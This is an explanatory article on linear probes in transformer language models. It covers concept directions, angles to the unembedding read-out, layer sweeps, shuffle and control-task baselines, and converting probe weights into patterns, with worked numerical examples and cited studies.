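# Linear probes, concept directions and the angle to a transformer's read-out

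## Concepts, probes and read-outs inside a transformer

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property might be the number of cats in a passage, the day of the year or the sentiment of a review. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, fit probes to find out what information a model holds at a given point in its computation, including information that does not appear in its answers.

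In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, to count items of a given kind in short passages. A probe's estimate from the model's internal state, rounded to the nearest whole number, was correct for 98.7% of the test prompts. The model's own answer was correct for 13.7%, even though Garcia restricted it to nine possible digits, where guessing would score about 11%. The direction in which the internal state changed with the count was nearly perpendicular to the directions the output layer uses for digits.

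Garcia considers that right angle a fault, a bottleneck between what the model computes and what it outputs. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) finds similar right angles in small transformers and argues that they are useful. Both claims concern the geometry of the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

### One token's path through the model

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The models that Oskin trained are small, with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has a row of 768 numbers in an embedding table. For the last token of a prompt, the model looks up the token's row and adds a second vector that encodes its position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

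The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

Each layer adds to it twice. First comes an attention block, which in Oskin's models has 12 heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at each available position by a matrix to get a "value" vector, takes a weighted average of those values across positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Attention is therefore how information travels from one token to another. The feed-forward block that follows works on each position alone: it expands the 768 numbers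 to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to 768. The vector that either block adds is its *write*. Both blocks work from a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, so the running sum itself stays intact. If h(ℓ) is the stream on entering layer ℓ and F stands for everything the layer adds, then

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)).

After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or *logit*, is the dot product of its row with the stream, which is calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities. Larger models work the same way. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers, a stream 4,096 numbers wide and a vocabulary of about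 152,000 tokens.

### What a probe assumes

A linear probe also takes a dot product with the stream, but a researcher supplies the weights. For a state h, it computes w·h + b, where the probe vector w has one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. To fit the probe, the researcher runs the unchanged model on many prompts for which the true value is known, records the state at a chosen layer and position, and picks the w and b whose estimates come closest to the true values. Garcia used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Such fits are usually scored by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. Garcia's probes for counts scored above 0.99 at most of the reported depths.

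There is no obvious reason why a weighted sum should be enough to recover a count or a date from a network full of non-linear functions. The idea that it often is enough goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the name covers two separate claims. One is *linear representation*, which says that the state is a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by the value of a concept:

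h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Here z₁ might be the number of cats and a₁ the *concept direction* for that number, the vector along which the state moves when the number changes. The other claim, *linear accessibility*, is that each concept has a probe vector wᵢ for which wᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis with the sum alone, but Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility is a stronger requirement. If at most k of m possible concepts are active in any one text, a non-linear decoder can work with a stream whose width grows like k·log(m/k), whereas a linear decoder needs a width that grows roughly with k². The vectors aᵢ and wᵢ can also differ, because wᵢ must be sensitive to its own concept's direction and insensitive to those of all the others.

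In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) identify three things researchers mean when they say a model represents a concept linearly. Some mean that differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie along one line. Others mean that a linear probe can measure the concept, and still others mean that adding a vector to the model's hidden state changes the concept in the output. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the second claim.

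The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that language models represent place and time linearly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year, which count against a strict version of the hypothesis. A circle does not fit on a line, so such a concept needs a *concept subspace*, the span of two or more directions. The same review still concludes that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts, while *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls the findings contradictory. For counts and dates, the exceptions are manageable. A researcher who suspects a circle can fit one linear probe to the sine of the date and another to its cosine.

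### The several things called a "read-out"

Papers in this area use "read-out" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A *fitted probe* is a researcher's instrument. The model ran before the probe existed and runs the same way without it.

The *output read-out* is the set of rows of the unembedding matrix. These rows are part of the model, and only they turn the final state into logits.

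Later layers also read the stream. Each block begins by taking dot products between the normalised stream and its own input weights. Elhage and colleagues calculate what one layer picks up from another by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. The product acts as a "virtual weight" connecting the two directly, however many layers lie between. An attention head typically works with only 64 dimensions, so different layers can exchange information in subspaces that are largely unrelated to one another or to the unembedding.

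A fitted probe and the output read-out can give different answers even when they use nearly the same vector. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) fitted probes to the last layer of seven models at the position where each model outputs its answer. The probes recovered the true count in roughly 92 to 98% of cases, while the models' own accuracy ranged from about 30 to 89%. The paper notes that this does not prove the unembedding uses the coordinates the probe found.

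The output read-out gives the residual stream a set of directions with a known meaning, one unembedding row per token. The stream's own axes are no more meaningful than any others because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the model behaves exactly as before if the stream is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. Oskin therefore measures angles against the unembedding rows. A vector that is nearly orthogonal to those rows is *off-axis*.

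### A right angle in three dimensions

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

A toy model has a stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "many" and "few". The unembedding row for "many" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "few" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both rows have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Earlier layers have computed a count and stored it along the third axis, (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to both rows. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) therefore reads the count perfectly. The table shows two inputs, ignoring normalisation for now.

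| | Count of 3 | Count of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| State | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 7) |
| Probe's estimate | 3 | 7 |
| Logits for "many" and "few" | 2.0 and 2.2 | 2.0 and 2.2 |
| State after one more block | (2.6, 1, 3) | (3.4, 1, 7) |
| Logits for "many" and "few" | 2.6 and 2.68 | 3.4 and 3.32 |

If the model unembeds the first state, it outputs "few" for both inputs. The count doesn't affect the logits because each unembedding row multiplies the third coordinate by zero. If one more block runs first, reading the third coordinate and adding a fifth of its value along the first axis, the output for the second input changes to "many". The count's direction is still at a right angle to both unembedding rows, but the count now determines the output through what the block wrote along the first axis.

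The arithmetic generalises. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) splits the vector an attention head writes into a part along the answer token's direction u and a remainder orthogonal to u. The remainder contributes exactly zero to the head's direct score for that token. What it may do by way of later layers is outside the score. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the whole route from a mid-network state to the output in one line:

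logits = Norm[h(ℓ) + all writes from layer ℓ onwards] · W_U,

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The state h(ℓ) enters this formula twice, once as itself and once as the input from which the layers compute those writes. Orthogonality to the output read-out closes only the direct path.

Real models differ from the toy in two ways. First, normalisation divides the state by a measure of its overall size, and an off-axis component adds to that size. If the normalisation has no additive term, the component scales all the logits by the same factor, which changes the prediction's confidence but not the ranking of the tokens. Second, Oskin defines off-axis content as content invisible to the unembedding, but 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions will normally span the whole space, leaving no direction exactly orthogonal to all of them. Nearly orthogonal directions are much easier to find. When Elhage and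 colleagues analysed the unembeddings of wide models, they found them concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, with most of the rest free for other uses.

Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, considers a state h = au + bv, where u and v are unit-length directions representing two concepts. Reading h along u gives a + b(u·v), where the second term is cross-talk from v. Orthogonality removes this cross-talk, but the two concepts may still be logically related, statistically dependent or causally connected inside the model.

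### The logit lens

Setting the later writes in Belrose and colleagues' formula to zero gives the *logit lens*, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate state h(ℓ) to show which tokens score highest. In GPT-2, where the method began in 2020, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. The lens is less dependable in other models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers its top choice was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Their *tuned lens* addresses this by first passing the state through a learned linear map with an offset, one per layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. The need for that map hints that intermediate states carry usable content in directions the unembedding does not pick up, so the absence of meaningful tokens in the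 logit lens is weak evidence that a state holds nothing.

### Which angle is which

"The probe is orthogonal to the model" could describe several different measurements, so it helps to say which two things each angle is measured between.

A model stores a concept along a *concept direction*, and a researcher recovers it with a *probe vector*. Garg and colleagues prove that the angle between the two can be close to ninety degrees even when the probe is accurate.

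The angle between a *concept direction* and an *unembedding row* is relevant to the direct path to the logits. In Garcia's counting result, the cosine between the count direction and the digit rows never exceeded 0.032 in size, so the angle was within two degrees of a right angle. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions would give much the same result. Garcia calls the count vector a "count-encoding direction" in some places and a "probe direction" in others, which makes it easy to confuse this angle with the one between a probe vector and an unembedding row. Oskin measures a related angle, the *write angle*, between the model's final logits and the logits produced by passing a block's write through the final normalisation and the unembedding. That angle is measured in a space with one dimension per token, so its degrees are not interchangeable with Garcia's.

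The angle between a *probe vector* and a *causal subspace* bears on whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A causal subspace is a set of directions that change the model's answer when altered, and researchers find it by intervening on the model's state as it runs. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found one for questions about the number of days between two dates, and it lay 88 degrees from their probe directions. Deleting the probe directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while deleting the causal subspace lowered it from 42% to zero. They warn that the angle alone could not have shown whether the model used the probe directions, because a direction orthogonal to one causal subspace may still affect the output by another route.

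All these angles are computed with the ordinary dot product, but Park and colleagues show that training does not single out this inner product. Multiplying the unembedding rows by any invertible matrix and the final states by its inverse transpose leaves every next-token probability the same but changes most angles. A right angle between a state direction and an unembedding row is preserved because their dot product remains zero, but the difference between 80 and 88 degrees is not.

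## Finding the layer and token position where a concept can be read

Measuring any of these angles requires a direction, which comes from one layer and one token position. A probe fitted at layer 10 can have quite different weights from one fitted at layer 20, and so make a different angle with the unembedding rows. Researchers usually choose a layer with a *layer sweep*, in which they fit a separate probe at every layer and compare the probes on prompts not used for fitting. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to intermediate layers in 2016. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the prompts and controls.

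### Building and splitting the prompts

A sweep needs prompts for which the researcher knows the true value of the concept. For a count or a date, each prompt is labeled with a number. For a concept that is either present or absent, researchers often write contrastive pairs, which are two texts that differ as little as possible apart from the concept.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) took their toxicity examples from a dataset that pairs each toxic sentence with a detoxified rewrite, so a sentence's topic doesn't reveal its label. For truthfulness they mixed statements about cities, Spanish-English translations and counterfactuals, because a probe fitted to statements about cities alone may learn geography. They used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept, so always guessing the same class would score 50%.

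Pairs can still encode the wrong contrast. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), 31 people rated a sample of the pairs for 17 concepts. The ratings showed that the negative examples for "moral valence" were morally bad, when they should have been morally neutral. A probe separates good from bad as easily as good from neutral, so its accuracy did not reveal the error. For another concept, data exfiltration, about 72% of the original pairs had their labels swapped.

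Some confounds are inherent in the task because one concept determines another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by reading the 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three language models. They fitted a geometric shape, such as a helix, to the states for each concept, removed the directions of related concepts, and fitted the shape again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not increase, and they classed the shape as inherited from a related concept. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly, which suits a study of successful arithmetic, but a study of what a model computes and fails to output would also need problems it answered incorrectly.

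Henry next sets some prompts aside for testing. A random split often overstates the probe's accuracy, because the fitting data may contain near-copies of test prompts. The two prompts in a contrastive pair are small edits of each other, so he keeps both on the same side of the split. Prompts that share a template, the fixed wording around the part that varies, also need to stay together.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the template matters for probes of "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, put the same task texts in each, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs of test and ordinary framings in ten models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749, an angle of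 about 68 degrees, for directions from different wordings. A researcher who used one wording and split the tasks at random would have thought the direction almost perfectly reproducible.

The wording also changed whether the probe's score rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël found both signs again in two other model families. One precaution is to fit a probe on several templates and test it on others. For counts, one might fit it on comma-separated lists and test it on full sentences.

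### Choosing the token position

In a decoder-only transformer, a position receives information only from itself and from earlier positions. A probe therefore has to read at or after the text that determines the concept.

The state at the last token of the prompt can contain information from every earlier token, and the model computes its next-token logits there. Kumar and colleagues read at the final "=" of each problem because earlier work had found that models assemble the answer at that position. Every prompt ends in the same token, so the token's identity can't reveal the label. This position is also the natural choice for measuring an angle to the output read-out, because the unembedding rows multiply the final state there.

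The last token can also be a poor place to read a concept. Palit and colleagues contrasted questions that need several steps of reasoning with questions that need one remembered fact. At their chosen layer, the probe's scores at the last token were negative for every test prompt, which they interpret as the absence of a reasoning signal there.

An entity token, such as "cats" or the "23" in 23 × 17, is a good place to probe for a property of one word or name. Reading there can show what the model has computed about the entity before attention carries it elsewhere. If the name spans several tokens, the last one is the first position with access to the whole name. However, later text cannot affect the state at an entity token. The word itself is also usually easy to read there, so a probe can do well by memorising words.

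Averaging the states over all tokens helps when nobody knows where the information is. But the average mixes in a lot of shared wording, and no layer of the model works with it, so its angle to the unembedding rows is hard to interpret. Noël averaged over tokens, then read at the last token instead to check whether averaging had caused the disagreement between wordings. The cosine was 0.3520, slightly lower than before, so averaging was not the cause.

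### Fitting a probe at every layer

After fixing the prompts and token position, the researcher runs the unchanged model once per prompt and stores (caches) the residual stream at that position after every layer. For a model with 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, 10,000 prompts produce about 600 million numbers, or 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The embedding is also worth storing, as layer 0. If every prompt ends in "=", that token's embedding is always the same, so a probe on it should do no better than chance. In a model that adds a position vector to the embedding, a score above chance means that the probe can predict the label from the prompt's length.

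For a numerical concept, ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where hᵢ is the state for prompt i, yᵢ is the true value and λ sets the penalty on large weights. For a concept with two classes, logistic regression converts the same weighted sum s = w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and usually applies a similar penalty. The researcher picks λ by trying a range of values on part of the fitting data, leaving the test prompts alone.

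A simpler method subtracts the mean state of the negative examples from the mean state of the positive ones and uses the difference as the direction. Henry compared this with logistic regression in 102 combinations of model and concept, scoring both by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Logistic regression averaged 0.998 and the difference in means 0.965. Most of the gap came from the 22 combinations where the difference in means scored below 0.95. In those, logistic regression scored 0.119 higher on average.

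The sweep produces a graph of held-out score against depth. The graph can depend on details that papers tend to leave out, such as whether an average over tokens includes the beginning-of-text token, or which layers can be chosen as the best. Noël tried 12 versions of a published method, all consistent with its description, and found that the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the final score, far more than differences between models did.

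### What the controls exclude

If the stream has more coordinates than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. The basic control is to shuffle the labels, fit the probe again and score it on held-out prompts. Repeating this many times gives a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as good as the real one. When the claim is about the best layer in a sweep, each shuffle should repeat the whole sweep, because the best of 36 chance scores is higher than a typical chance score.

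Kumar and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each combination of model, task, layer and concept. They kept a direction if the average states for different values of the concept varied along it more than in 99% of the shuffles. By this standard, the concept was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations. The test guards against chance results, but it doesn't show that the direction is specific to that concept. In the same data, between 78% and 91% of concept pairs had directions that aligned more closely than expected by chance.

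A plain shuffle can also destroy patterns that a probe might exploit, which makes the control too easy to beat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that classify states from many positions as recovering or failed. If most states at one position recover and most at another fail, a probe can score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate. The real probes still beat these controls, by 0.284 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with nested brackets, its control probes stayed near 24%, the score that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%.

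Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise about individual words, which none of these shuffles measures. They fitted probes to ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared. If they drew the adverb tag for "cat", they labelled every "cat" in the data as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

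A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence that it found anything in the model that the linear probe missed.

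Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation because they give each word the same tag everywhere, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so success on a control task does not come from the probe alone. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the model makes words easy to identify. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)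 still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. Given these objections, selectivity is safer to use for comparing probes or layers under the same control than as an absolute measure of what a model represents.

Researchers often use a network with random weights as another baseline, because probes can succeed even on untrained networks. Testing on held-out templates rules out probes that depend on one particular wording.

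### Four rules, four layers

Even after a well-controlled sweep, the researcher still has to choose a layer. The table shows invented results for the middle layers of a network. "Separation" is the distance between the average positive and average negative states, divided by the spread within each group.

| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 61% | 78% | 90% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
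| Mean probe score, positive examples | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Separation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 8 and separation at layer 7. The "belief point" rule of Palit and colleagues selects layer 6, where the mean score rises most steeply. Henry's method selects layer 10, the layer just after the low point in separation at layer 9. The choice would hardly matter if the concept's direction were the same at all these layers.

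### Geometric Evolution Maps

Henry measured how much the concept direction changes between layers for 17 concepts in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters (493 concept-model pairs). The direction at each layer was the difference between the mean positive and mean negative states at the last token. Henry then divided each network into stretches at the low points of the separation curve, averaging 2.21 stretches per pair, and compared the directions at the start and end of each stretch.

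The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the pairs and below 0.1, which is close to a right angle, in 15.4%.

The directions would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed, because each is an estimate. Henry split the examples in half and estimated the direction separately from each half at the layer of greatest separation. In seven models the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970, so noise of that size can't explain a drop to 0.285. This comparison somewhat understates the noise, because estimates are noisier at the start of a stretch, where Henry did not measure it. The average also depends on where each stretch begins and ends, because shorter stretches show less change.

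A probe trained at one layer might still read the concept at a later layer, even if the difference between the class means points in a very different direction there. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference between the class means at one layer equals the previous layer's difference plus the difference between the classes' mean outputs. Suppose the first difference is (1, 0) and the next layers add (0, 3). The new difference is (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the old one, yet the first coordinate still separates the classes exactly as before.

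A *Geometric Evolution Map* is the record of these directions across one stretch. The method uses the direction at the stretch's last layer, which Henry calls the settled direction, as its probe and tests it at the next layer, the *handoff layer*. The deepest stretch always runs to the end of the network, so its handoff layer is the final layer. In the other 598 stretches, the settled direction had a mean cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, so it still changes somewhat after it "settles". Henry did not measure whether it lasts to the output.

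To validate the choice of layer, Henry deleted the concept direction from the residual stream and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Deleting it at the handoff layers removed more separation than deleting it at the layers of peak separation in 341 of the 493 pairs (69.2%). But this comparison favors the handoff layers, because they are never earlier than the peak and a later deletion leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry instead compared them with the same number of other layers at similar depths, deletion at the handoff layers removed more separation in 263 pairs (53.3%), no better than chance.

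The first version of the paper claimed a gain of 32.5 percentage points over layers of similar depth. That figure compared deletions at several layers with a deletion at one, and Henry has withdrawn the claim. The remaining evidence suggests that it is better to read after the peak, but that the handoff layer itself is not special. This conclusion is tentative because the measure favours later deletions.

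The evidence for the directions is stronger. Deleting a concept direction at the handoff layer removed 66.3% of the separation on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. This average covers 472 pairs. It excludes pairs where deletion failed to reduce separation, most of which were in the GPT-2 family. All of these tests measure separation inside the network, not changes in the model's output.

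### The belief point

Palit and colleagues argue that probe accuracy is a poor guide to the layer where a model builds a concept. Information stays in the residual stream once a layer has added it, so a probe can still be accurate many layers after the relevant computation. They instead look for the "belief point", the layer where the mean probe score of the positive examples rises most from the previous layer. They also require accuracy there to be within 2 to 8% of its peak.

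In Gemma-2-2B, the rule selected layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness, with accuracies between 80% and 90%. Llama-3.2-1B gave less convincing results. For truthfulness the rule selected layer 1, where the probe scored 55.2% on balanced classes. Because the rule picks the layer with the steepest rise, it always selects one, even when the concept is barely detectable.

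Another weakness of the rule is that it uses only the positive examples. If the scores of both classes rise together, for instance because the residual stream vectors grow longer, the rule can register a jump even though the classes are no better separated. Plotting the gap between the class means, divided by the spread within each class, would guard against this.

The belief point and the handoff layer are useful for different purposes. The steepest rise is a reasonable place to look for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that write the concept. By Henry's measurements, though, the direction is probably still changing there, so an angle measured at that point may not hold a few layers later. For angles to the output read-out, it makes more sense to measure at several layers from the separation peak onwards and report the range.

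### Signs of a bad localisation

A score that is high from the first layers and stays flat often means that individual words reveal the label. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, toxicity was readable from early layers in both models, and two features in Gemma's first layer, which respond to insults and slurs, carried most of the signal. Prompts that use the same words under different labels can test for this, such as a slur in an abusive message and in a neutral report about such a message. A flat curve isn't always a fault, and Garcia's near-flat curve for counts needs a separate explanation.

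A probe that works on only one template is another bad sign, and a random split will hide this. The score has to stay high on wordings that were not in the fitting data, and the directions fitted on different wordings should be similar.

Directions that change with the random seed, or with the half of the data used for fitting, usually mean too few examples. In Henry's split-half test, the cosine was only 0.760 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with at least 0.966 for the seven other models. The two halves gave the same handoff layer for just 3 of 16 concepts. Probes on this model still classified held-out examples well, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Stability across seeds is only a minimum requirement, since Noël's directions were almost identical across tasks but 68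 degrees apart across wordings.

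## Separating the direction that carries a concept from the direction that reads it

A probe vector has to respond to its concept and also cancel anything else in the state that would disturb the estimate. This cancelling can make the vector point far from the concept direction, so a fitted probe's weights do not reliably show the direction in which the model stores the concept.

Neuroscientists met this problem early, because they fit linear classifiers to brain recordings and draw maps of the weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels. Channel 1 picks up a signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). On a map of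 those weights, both channels look equally important although channel 2 contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who relied on the map could cut the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues call the vector of weights a *filter* and the vector of the signal's strength in each channel a *pattern*. Here the pattern is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the filter. In a transformer, the channels are the coordinates of the residual stream, the filter is the probe vector and the pattern is the concept direction.

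### From class means to probe weights

Both vectors have simple formulas when the concept has two values, such as toxic and not toxic. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean states without and with the concept. The pattern is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, because it gives the average change in each coordinate when the concept is present rather than absent.

To derive the filter, suppose that the states in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around their mean. Suppose also that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how far each pair of coordinates varies together. For a state h, the log of the ratio between its probability density in class 1 and in class 0 is

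−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀).

When the brackets are multiplied out, the two terms in hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancel. What remains is (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates with weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is the linear discriminant, and under these assumptions no other classifier is more accurate. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions with more variance within a class. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the probe vector points along the difference of means.

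Multiplying both sides by Σ undoes the step and recovers the pattern from the probe weights:

a ∝ Σw.

Haufe and colleagues prove that the conversion works for any linear probe if Σ is the covariance of all the states together. For the linear discriminant, this overall covariance and the within-class covariance give the same direction. For several probes, the formula is A = ΣWS⁻¹, where the columns of W are the probe vectors, the columns of A are the patterns and S is the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs. With one probe, Σw is the covariance between each coordinate and the probe's output, so a researcher can compute it without building the full matrix.

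In their worked example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and Σ has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The second channel has the same mean in both classes and almost no correlation with the label (0.04). The linear discriminant nonetheless gives it twice the weight of the first channel, w ∝ (1, 2), because the two channels share noise that the second helps to cancel. This raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum. The filter w is 63 degrees from the pattern, and multiplying it by Σ recovers the pattern's direction: Σw ∝ (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0).

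The angle can be much wider than that, depending on how unevenly the states vary across directions. If the largest variance along any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine between the linear discriminant and the difference of means can fall as low as 2√κ/(κ + 1). The angle can therefore reach about 79 degrees for κ = 100 and 89 degrees for κ = 10,000.

Haufe and colleagues also tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99, and the plain covariance of each channel with the label did about as well. The weights also varied much more between datasets than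 the patterns did. If two halves of the data give different probe vectors, the concept direction may therefore still be stable, which can be checked by converting both vectors to patterns and comparing them.

The conversion cannot fix a bad probe. If the probe's output contains some of the nuisance, the pattern will too. The conversion also cannot separate concepts that occur together. If the toxic examples also tend to be short, the difference of means will include the direction for length. This is one reason Palit and colleagues, like Henry, used careful contrastive pairs.

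### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends on what the vector is for. A researcher needs the concept direction to measure an angle to the unembedding rows or to push the state towards a concept. The difference of means estimates this direction for a concept with two values. For a number y, such as a count, the estimate is Cov(h, y)/Var(y), the vector of slopes from regressing each coordinate of h on y separately.

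Ridge regression is better for estimating a number from a state. In terms of covariances, its weights are

w = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ Cov(h, y),

where n is the number of prompts, I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty. When λ is small, this is a filter. As λ grows, the term in I swamps Σ and the weights turn towards Cov(h, y), which is the pattern. The direction of a ridge probe therefore depends on the penalty, and so does every angle measured from it. A paper that reports such an angle should report λ too, or convert the weights to a pattern first.

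For classes, logistic regression serves the same purpose without assuming that the states are Gaussian. If they are Gaussian with a shared covariance, it converges on the direction of the linear discriminant as the amount of data grows. When the stream is wide enough for the probe to separate the fitting data perfectly, unpenalised weights grow without limit, so the penalty matters here too. Henry's finding that logistic regression classified better than the difference of means is expected, because the difference of means is a pattern and does not cancel nuisances.

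Principal component analysis ignores the labels and finds the directions in which the states vary most, so it is a risky way to look for a single concept. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the first component would probably have followed the distractor. The method is more useful on class means, such as the mean state for each day of the week, where it can show whether the seven means lie on a line or a circle.

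### A concept and a nuisance in two dimensions

Suppose that a concept with value z lies along a = (1, 0), and that a nuisance with value t, say the length of the text, lies φ degrees away along n = (cos φ, sin φ). The state is h = za + tn. A probe vector b returns z regardless of t if b·a = 1 and b·n = 0. (From here on, b is a vector of weights and not the constant in a probe's formula.) The condition b·a = 1 makes its first coordinate 1, and b·n = 0 then makes its second −cot φ:

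b = (1, −cot φ).

With φ = 10°, z = 3 and t = 2, the state is (4.97, 0.35). The probe computes 4.97 − 5.67 × 0.35, which is 3 up to rounding. Projecting the state onto a would give 4.97, because that projection includes most of the nuisance.

| Angle φ between concept and nuisance | Probe vector b | Angle between a and b | Length of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.0 |
| 30° | (1, −1.7) | 60° | 2.0 |
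| 10° | (1, −5.7) | 80° | 5.8 |
| 1° | (1, −57.3) | 89° | 57.3 |

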